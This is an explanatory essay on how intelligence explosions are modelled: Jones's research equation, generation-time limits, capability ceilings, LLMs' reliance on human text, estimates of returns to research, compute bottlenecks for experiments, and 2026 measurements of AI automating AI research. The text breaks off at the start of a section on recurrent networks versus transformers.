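# How AI architectures other than large language models could change an intelligence explosion

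## How an intelligence explosion is modelled

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI at an increasing rate, so that capability rises very fast. Recursive self-improvement drives it: AI does some or all of the research that makes the next AI better, and the better AI then does more of that research. Most attempts to quantify this feedback loop use figures from large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. LLMs learn first from vast amounts of human-written text, and developers train them in separate generations that each need a great deal of computing power. An AI built by another method might share none of these features. It could improve faster or slower, level off at a different capability, or become able to do AI research at a different time. Estimating these differences first requires a model of the feedback loop.

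### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes the passage in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

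The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument only implies repetition, in which one system creates a second, which creates a third. The argument also leaves the size of each step open, and repetition alone doesn't make an explosion. If the steps were worth a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they would never add up to more than one. Much therefore depends on whether the machines get better at research faster than research gets harder, and on how long each step takes.

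The idea is influential among people who build AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, traces the expectation that AI will outdo every earlier technological revolution to this loop. People disagree about whether the loop has already started. AI researchers now use AI in their own work, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of this. Some observers see the early stages of what Good described, while others compare AI to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which also sped up technical work without setting off an intelligence explosion.

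### Training, architecture and paradigm

Nearly every current AI system is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these values by repeating a cycle: the network produces an output, a learning signal indicates how good the output was, and a learning rule uses that signal to make small changes to the weights. The cycle runs an enormous number of times.

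Compute is the number of calculations needed to train or run a system. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication), and the word can also mean the chips that do the calculating. Running one copy of a finished system takes far less compute than training it, so a company with enough chips to train a leading system can then run many copies at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands. These copies would make up an automated research workforce.

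Developers train LLMs in stages. The first, pretraining, usually takes the most compute. The network predicts the next word of a human-written text and learns from the actual next word. Shorter fine-tuning runs then shape the model for particular tasks. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a test, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR requires problems and a checker, but the model doesn't need a person's worked solutions to copy.

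An architecture is the design of an AI's network. A recurrent network, for example, processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer, the design used in today's LLMs, relates the words to one another directly. Both can learn from the same text. A paradigm is the whole method of making an AI: its architecture, its learning rule and the source it learns from. Replacing human text with games that a system plays against itself changes the paradigm, even if the network stays the same. Forethought counts both architectures and paradigms as software, which covers roughly everything except the hardware. Software also includes scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other models) and techniques for getting good data.

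Learning more is also different from improving the method of learning. A chess program that plays another million games gets better at chess, but its architecture and learning rule stay the same, and extra games eventually stop helping much. A system that finds a better learning rule makes later systems easier to build or more capable, including the one that searches for the next rule. Good's loop needs such improvements in method, and more practice with the old method won't drive it. Ord describes a borderline case, an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold. He expects this to bring some improvements but thinks it very unlikely to lead to an intelligence explosion while the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

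### The growth equation

Several recent models of AI self-improvement start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Ord gives the derivation in a few lines.

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much research work of a fixed quality an AI system does with a given amount of compute. Let C be the compute available for running automated researchers. Their total labour, L, is then

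L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. The formula doesn't include human researchers, so it describes the period after AI has taken over all of the research.

Jones's equation gives the rate at which efficiency rises:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for a single researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast if λ = 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ = 0.5, because teams chase the same idea or spend their time coordinating. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas once researchers have found the easy ones, which economists call fishing out. With β = 0, a research staff of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 1, that percentage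 halves each time efficiency doubles.

Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

To isolate what software can do on existing chips, we hold compute constant. Everything in front of the final A is then a fixed number, and the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, determines whether efficiency doubles faster or slower over time. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last, so doublings speed up if the exponent is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and efficiency grows exponentially.

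Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. It starts with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress accelerates into an explosion. Research gets harder in both cases, with β about 1.58 in the first and 0.58 in the second, while λ is 1 in both.

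The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for the ratio λ/β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is what most people mean by returns to research. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, when λ equals β, but they measure different things. A field with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 has the same ratio, 2, as a field with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1. Their exponents are 1.4 and 1.1, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last in the first field and 93% as long in the second. When β is close to 1, the ratio and the exponent are nearly equal, so a mix-up can go unnoticed. For example, both are 1.39 for the averages that Chan and colleagues take from earlier estimates, λ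 = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Ord's reading of λ as duplicated effort doesn't allow values above 1, so the estimate of 1.40 may reflect something else, perhaps the compute that grew alongside the workforce.

Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, so the equation may be less reliable at the far higher rates at issue here. Strictly, the derivation describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also put research into becoming more intelligent. But the efficiency measure, A, may also overstate progress. Ord observes that unlimited efficiency would not obviously make a system good at work where no algorithm can rate the output, and that RLVR may stall where verifiable rewards run out.

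### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. How long they take depends heavily on the difference λ − β:

| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 12 months | 5.2 months | 1.8 months | about 56 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
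| −0.3 | 12 months | 27.6 months | 78 months | about 363 months |
| +0.3, no round shorter than 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | about 72 months |

With +0.3, each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes less than five years. With −0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the same gain takes thirty years. Measurements of AI research are rough and noisy, and a shift of 0.3 either way is well within the uncertainty of present estimates.

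In the last row, each doubling counts as one round of the improvement loop, and no round can take less than six months, because somebody has to design, train and test the new system. The first four rounds are unaffected. The fifth would have taken 5.2 months but now takes 6, as do all the later ones, so the total rises from 56 months to 72. The delay grows with the number of doublings. Twenty doublings take about 63 months without the minimum and 132 with it.

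### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

Without a minimum, the doublings in the +0.3 case keep getting shorter. The twentieth takes about a week, and the entire infinite series fits into about 64 months. Efficiency therefore rises towards infinity as the end of that period approaches. On a graph, the curve gets ever closer to a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, and mathematicians say the model has a singularity there.

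Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some earlier point. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a good precedent for caution in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same family to two millennia of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which is impossible for a real population.

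Forethought published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, on 28 August 2026. Ord's main contribution in the paper is to ask what an asymptote would physically require. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately helped with further research. In practice, improvement happens in rounds. AI devises a change, the change leads to a new or modified system, and only then does it help with further research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

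If generation time has a minimum, however small, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is finite, however fast the amounts grow. An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many rounds within a finite time, which is possible only if the time per round shrinks towards zero.

The rounds also have to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on all fit inside one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also approach zero length, but their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many finish by any given date. The only other requirement for an asymptote is that the gains add up without an upper bound, so they can still get smaller from round to round. In one of Ord's examples,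 the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A, so A grows extremely fast, but there is no asymptote. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A, and there is an asymptote.

The argument is mathematically sound, and Li and colleagues reach the same result with a different method. They add a fixed delay to the growth equation, so that research at any moment depends on the AI of some time earlier, and show that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. Growth is still extremely fast when λ is larger than β. In the long run, the total number of doublings so far is multiplied by roughly λ/β over each delay period.

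The practical question is how short rounds can get. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes loops of very different lengths. A successor to today's chip-printing technology might take decades, a better pretraining method months, and a better scaffold seconds. Ord thinks the loops that take seconds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they soon stop producing gains if nothing else changes. The longer loops could shorten a great deal, but each probably has a minimum length. He therefore thinks an explosion is more likely to be faster than exponential but without an asymptote.

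An earlier Forethought report argued that rounds could shrink. If research made training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to make runs a third as long and the rest to make systems ten times as large. The report adds that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, runs could eventually approach zero duration. "Somewhat shorter" is too weak to meet Ord's condition, as the series of a half, a third and a quarter shows, and runs can't shrink indefinitely anyway. But the report's main conclusion, that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, still holds because it doesn't depend on an asymptote.

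Even with a minimum round length, the pace might not be manageable. In the worked example, every round brought exactly one doubling, so growth became exponential once the rounds stopped shrinking. But each round might bring more doublings than the last. If every round lasted six months and the first four brought one, two, three and four doublings, the ten doublings would take two years. Ord similarly points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

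### Ceilings

An intelligence explosion has to level off eventually, whatever its speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six points at which it might. The first is training data, because the data available before or during the explosion may contain too little about some skills, especially those that are hard to put into words. The second is the algorithmic paradigm, because even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system the same compute could support. The third is the hardware paradigm, because an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits. The fourth is a higher limit, set by the energy and matter within reach. The fifth is higher still and is the limit of intelligence itself, because even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't foresee everything in a chaotic world. The sixth possibility is that progress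 stalls before any of these points because of some limitation of the AI that started the explosion.

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might level off well below the near-omniscience that some discussions picture, and that two explosions need not end at the same level. This is perhaps the most useful part of the list for comparing kinds of AI, because the limits set by data and algorithms are specific to particular paradigms. Forethought guesses, with large uncertainty, that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (roughly forty doublings) before it meets physical limits. A paradigm that ran out of data after ten doublings would stop far short of those limits.

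Ord expects the limits to take effect one after another. Efficiency grows exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as AI takes over and the rounds shorten. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate than before. Later, it levels off as efficiency approaches its ceiling.

### Where the type of AI enters the model

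A different architecture could most obviously change the returns to research. The values of λ and β describe how people have improved particular kinds of program, and they vary from one kind to another. Forethought reports central estimates of λ/β by the research institute Epoch that run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, with computer vision at 1.4. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for vision alone, but they give no reason to expect one value to hold for every method. A new paradigm might offer many new easy improvements or only a few.

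Generation time depends on how a system incorporates improvements. Chan and colleagues say that current training runs take three months or more, and that repeatedly improving the same model might avoid this delay. An AI that could adopt a better method without being retrained from scratch would have much shorter generations, although designing and testing the change would still take time.

The ceiling depends largely on the learning signal and its source. Human-written text, games with a clear winner and machine-checkable proofs stop providing a useful signal at different points. A signal that never runs out may still cover only a narrow range of skills, so the ceiling would be high for those skills and low for everything else.

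The growth equation includes the compute that runs the researchers but not the compute that their experiments use. Yet most ideas in AI have to be tested before anyone knows whether they work. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not help much, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. It is unsettled whether experiments have to grow in this way. Forethought points to OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of its model GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute, as a reason to think they may not. A type of AI that researchers could test reliably at small scale, or that needed little compute to begin with, would loosen this constraint considerably.

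The remaining place is the point at which AI can do AI research, because L = C × A holds only from then on. Before that, people do at least some of the work and can slow down the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The amount of computation the first capable systems need also matters. Forethought considers a case in which such a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts.

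However, the AI that does the research and the AI it improves can be of different types. Forethought raises the possibility that automated researchers who are short of compute would abandon machine learning entirely for systems they design explicitly and don't have to train. A paradigm that could never have started the loop might therefore enter it later, through research done by LLMs.

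## Large language models and their dependence on human text

LLMs are the only kind of AI in which people can already observe part of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, because laboratories use current models to help build the next ones. LLMs are first trained on an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other reasons. This text gives them a head start in AI research, but it may also limit how far they can go.

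### One round of the loop

A round of model improvement begins with an idea, such as a stricter filter for the training text. LLMs can summarise earlier papers and suggest variations, and they then write much of the code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This figure probably overstates the gain in research, since AI makes long code easy to write and someone still has to decide what to build.

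Researchers then test the idea in experiments, mostly training runs whose results never go into a product. An AI agent can launch the runs, restart the ones that crash and analyse the results. Experiments take most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

LLMs also write some of the training data for their successors, such as worked solutions that a program can check. Finally, the laboratory combines the changes that worked and trains a new model, which helps with the next round. In a small example of a complete round, Google DeepMind's LLM-based agent AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut LLM training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Halving training time would take about 70 gains of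 that size.

When AI helps develop a new large language model, nearly every step depends on human text. The new model learns from it in pretraining, and the AI that proposes ideas learned most of what it knows about research from papers and code that people wrote. Researchers also often compare two training methods by measuring how much compute each needs to predict human text equally well.

This dependence also helps explain why AI research is among the first advanced skills that LLMs acquire. Much of the field's writing and code is public, so the training data includes a great deal about how people build models. Researchers work on computers and don't need a factory or laboratory. Their experiments quickly produce numerical results, such as prediction error or running time, which developers can use to reward a model automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect that easily checked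 skills, such as programming and mathematics, could start to accelerate by themselves before the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

According to developers' own reports, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. Their judgement seems to be improving. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

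### Whether imitation has a ceiling

The argument that LLMs have a ceiling starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to match text that people wrote. If it succeeds completely, its writing and skill are indistinguishable from theirs. It may know more than any single person because it has read more, but nothing in its training pushes it towards a discovery that nobody has made. On this view, an LLM would help a laboratory use everything humanity knows about AI, but its contribution would level off near that point.

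Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, under certain conditions, a model that only imitates a group of experts can't outscore the best of them. If the model learns the mixture of their answers to the same questions perfectly, and gives each answer as often as they do, its average score is the average of theirs. The proof also needs every expert to be equally likely to answer any given question, which isn't true of human writing. Chemists write most of the chemistry, and a model that imitates whoever usually writes on each subject could outscore every individual expert overall.

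A common argument is that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability, because predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. For example, a chemist writing up an experiment reads the result off an instrument, but a model that has to predict the result in advance can only get it right reliably by working out the chemistry. The same model also has to predict what lawyers and programmers write, so perfect prediction would take far more skill than any one author has.

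This seems right about the training objective, which keeps rewarding improvement well past the human level, but training may achieve less in practice. Many details of a text are accidents that no amount of skill could predict, and a network of limited size may get more reward from learning common patterns than from learning to predict the results of experiments. A model may also have an ability without using it. A model that could predict the chemist's result might still write an ordinary chemistry paper when asked for one, because that is what usually follows such a request.

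Zhang and colleagues tested a narrower route past the ceiling in chess, where ratings measure skill. They started from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three transformers on these games, each with 50 million weights, and limited the first to players rated up to 1000, the second to 1300 and the third to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

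The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. At temperature 1, a model makes each move about as often as it predicts the players would. Near 0, it almost always makes the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training games, but the model limited to 1500 didn't surpass the strongest players in its training games.

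A simplified example shows how a model can play better chess than the players it imitates. Suppose each player has a 40% chance of finding the best move in any position, and their mistakes scatter over many different moves. A model that imitates them faithfully also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most popular move finds it every time. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote because it makes the model favor the most popular move. The improvement was smaller in the real experiment. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 matched Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time at low temperature and 23% at temperature 1, and most of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions.

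Voting helps only if people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group with ratings capped at 1500, and they suggest this is why the model trained on that group's games failed to improve. They say, roughly, that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random errors.

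The experiment refutes the simplest form of the ceiling, that a model can't outperform the best person it learned from. As Zhang and colleagues say, it doesn't support the stronger hope that imitation leads to new ideas. Making fewer errors would still be valuable in AI research, because a subtle bug can waste an expensive experiment. But a vote among past papers can't produce a learning rule that nobody has written about.

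Laboratories don't train language models only to imitate human text. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers whether or not a person has ever written them down. AIs doing AI research would also add information, because the result of an experiment on a new training method isn't in any existing text. An AI with fairly ordinary ideas could test a thousand of them and keep the one that works. Its progress would then depend on how many tests it had the compute to run, so compute would partly replace text as the limit.

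### The stock of text

Progress in LLMs could also slow if they run out of human text to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated 2024) forecast when the largest training datasets would match the size of all the usable public text that people have written. They measure text in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each equal to about 0.8 of an English word.

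"Will we run out of data?" estimates that Google's search index covers about 250 billion web pages, containing some 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor or repetitive to be useful, so the paper assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the paper treats as multiplying the supply by three to five. Taking a fifth of the raw text and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion tokens, close to the paper's central estimate of the supply after these adjustments.

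The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would match the stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. This would happen slightly earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

This is still a forecast. If datasets have kept to the trend, the largest would now hold roughly 60 to 90 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of the effective stock, but outsiders can't easily check whether they have. Cunningham and colleagues found little public data on the compute behind models released since 2024, and almost none on what laboratories spend on data.

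Exhausting the stock of human text wouldn't necessarily end progress. Villalobos and colleagues discuss AI-generated text, transfer from other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. They estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the video to 1,350 trillion. Researchers also disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Cunningham and colleagues report one view that most algorithmic progress was progress in data, through better filtering and better examples for later training. Another view is that most of it came from methods that get more out of the same data, in which case a shortage matters much less.

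For an intelligence explosion, the speed at which people write matters more than the exact date when human text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the text on the web grows by at most 10% a year. If AI research sped up a hundredfold, the supply of human text would barely grow in the meantime. LLMs would have to improve by some means other than training on more of it long before such an explosion ended.

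### Estimates of the returns to research

Even with enough data, the loop accelerates on fixed compute only if the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. Forethought's estimate, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They adjust it upwards because fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might raise the figure by up to a factor of two. They suggest that another factor of two might come from research that gives models new abilities, which measurements of efficiency mostly miss. After these adjustments, their best guess is about 1 to 4.

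They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more compute to work with every year and an explosion on existing chips would not. If no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the one before with returns of 0.5, and 71% as long with returns of 2. The range therefore includes both a feedback loop that fades and one that explodes. The adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and the upward ones alone could quadruple the starting figure.

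The newest estimate is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI dated 27 October. Most earlier estimates use the compute needed to train a system. Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run one, which determines how many automated researchers fit on a given stock of chips. He estimates that LLMs of equal ability became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86 in natural logarithms, gives returns of 1.07. He compares this with work by several other researchers, including Ho and Whitfill, who made separate estimates for language and vision, and Davidson and Houlden, who used vision data:

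| Source | Area | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | LLMs, mainly the compute to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Most of these ranges include 1. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, and only slightly. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how fast LLM software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly improvement that range from 1.5-fold (at small scale) to threefold for pretraining alone, and from 3.5-fold to tenfold for all LLM software. If research effort triples each year, the lowest and highest of these figures imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

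### Whether scarce compute for experiments stops the loop

These estimates of returns don't show what happens when AI labour multiplies but the number of chips doesn't. Each automated researcher would then have a smaller share of the compute for experiments. The dispute is about whether more thinking can compensate when each researcher runs fewer experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can replace scarce compute. If it is below 1, research output approaches a limit however much labour a laboratory adds. Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would need in each case. In the notation of the growth equation, their conditions are:

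- With σ above 1, λ has to exceed β, as in the model without experiments.
- With σ equal to 1, (1 − γ)λ has to exceed β, where γ measures the importance of compute in research. The more research depends on compute, the harder this is.
- With σ below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion.

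One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. A laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. By this test σ is 2.58, so labour and compute substitute well for each other.

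But a given amount of compute may produce fewer useful research results as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the scale of its largest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Data from the same laboratories and years therefore suggest either that limited compute can't stop an explosion or that it prevents one entirely, depending on what counts as an experiment.

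Neither figure is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI used one unit of compute on research for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This keeps the number of large experiments constant by assumption, as they acknowledge, so it is hard to learn from the data how laboratories respond when that number changes. The ratio also differs greatly from the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in the same year, though the two sources may define research differently.

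Without good measurements, people argue from how research works. Forethought expects abundant AI labour to get more from each experiment. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear and compare every result with all earlier ones. They could also work more on scaffolding and prompting, which need little compute. The savings are limited, because once nearly all experiments are well chosen and free of errors, further care adds little.

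Returns may also diminish faster than in the past. Forethought points out that growing compute kept opening up new scales at which nobody had yet looked for improvements, and researchers may have been collecting the easiest ones at each scale. With a fixed stock of chips, no new scales would open up. On balance, scarce compute seems very likely to slow the loop, but whether it would stop the loop is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could investigate this by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring each team's progress. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

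### How strong the loop is in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli describes what seems to be the same exercise, in which Anthropic staff divided model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check or reuse the ratings.

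The share of tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, and large speed-ups come only when little human work remains. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, and the staff moved over to the remaining 74% but worked no faster than before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues ask directly whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

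returns to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × gain in capability from better software > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 and estimate, from the link between training compute and capability, that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those 4.5 points then have to double research effort to produce the next doubling of efficiency, which works out to about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

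The actual gain seems to be smaller. In early 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Code programming agent, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Opus 4.8, the best model had gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold increase would mean a gain of about 4% per point. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

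The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because the threshold depends on the returns to research. If those returns are 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, rather than 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be just enough.

Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would lead to an explosion if they continued. He separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The distinction matters because adding more workers can't always make up for a lack of ability. He argues that no number of first-year students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An explosion needs both kinds of progress, because with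 efficiency gains alone, the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit research, while capability gains alone would spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates around 60% of the research work that AI couldn't do before. Part of the growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs, so he counts only the 46% that an earlier study attributes to software.

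His central estimate of the returns for capability is 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, but his estimate for efficiency is only 1.07. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so an explosion may be less likely than it suggests.

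The two papers are compatible, because the partly automated loop of 2026 can be too weak to sustain itself even if more complete automation would make it strong enough. Both papers depend on how fast LLM software becomes more efficient, which is poorly measured.

### What these estimates assume about the AI

The figures in this section describe LLMs, and some of them would mean little for another kind of AI. They rest on these assumptions:

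1. The AI learns from human text before it does any research. It therefore starts with most of the published knowledge about AI, and its main source of data hardly grows during an explosion.
2. AI research is among the first advanced skills it acquires, so automation of research can begin while the AI is still weak at many other things.
3. Past returns are a guide to future ones. Researchers earned those returns by improving a particular family of methods, with more compute and data every year.
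4. Software progress shows up as less compute for the same test score. This misses progress that lets a system do something new or learn from fewer examples.
5. Capability rises steadily with the compute and efficiency of training. The 4.5 points per doubling come from this relationship.
6. Training takes far more compute than running a copy, so the chips that trained one model can immediately run a very large research workforce.
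7. Improvements arrive mainly through new models, each of which needs months of training. A copy at work doesn't permanently learn from what it does.
8. Testing an idea usually means training a network, and the most informative tests may have to grow with the largest models.
9. The length of a task is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Tadepalli's estimate of capability depends on this, and it might fail for a system whose strengths differ from those of LLMs.

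## The change from recurrent networks to transformers

Estimates of the returns to research depend on how fast LLM software improves, and part of the measured improvement comes from language model developers' switch from recurrent networks to transformers around 2018. The new networks still learned by predicting human-written text, so the switch is a fairly clean example of changing the architecture while the rest of the paradigm stays the same. It is also the only large architecture change whose effect on the progress curve researchers have measured.

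### How the two networks read a text

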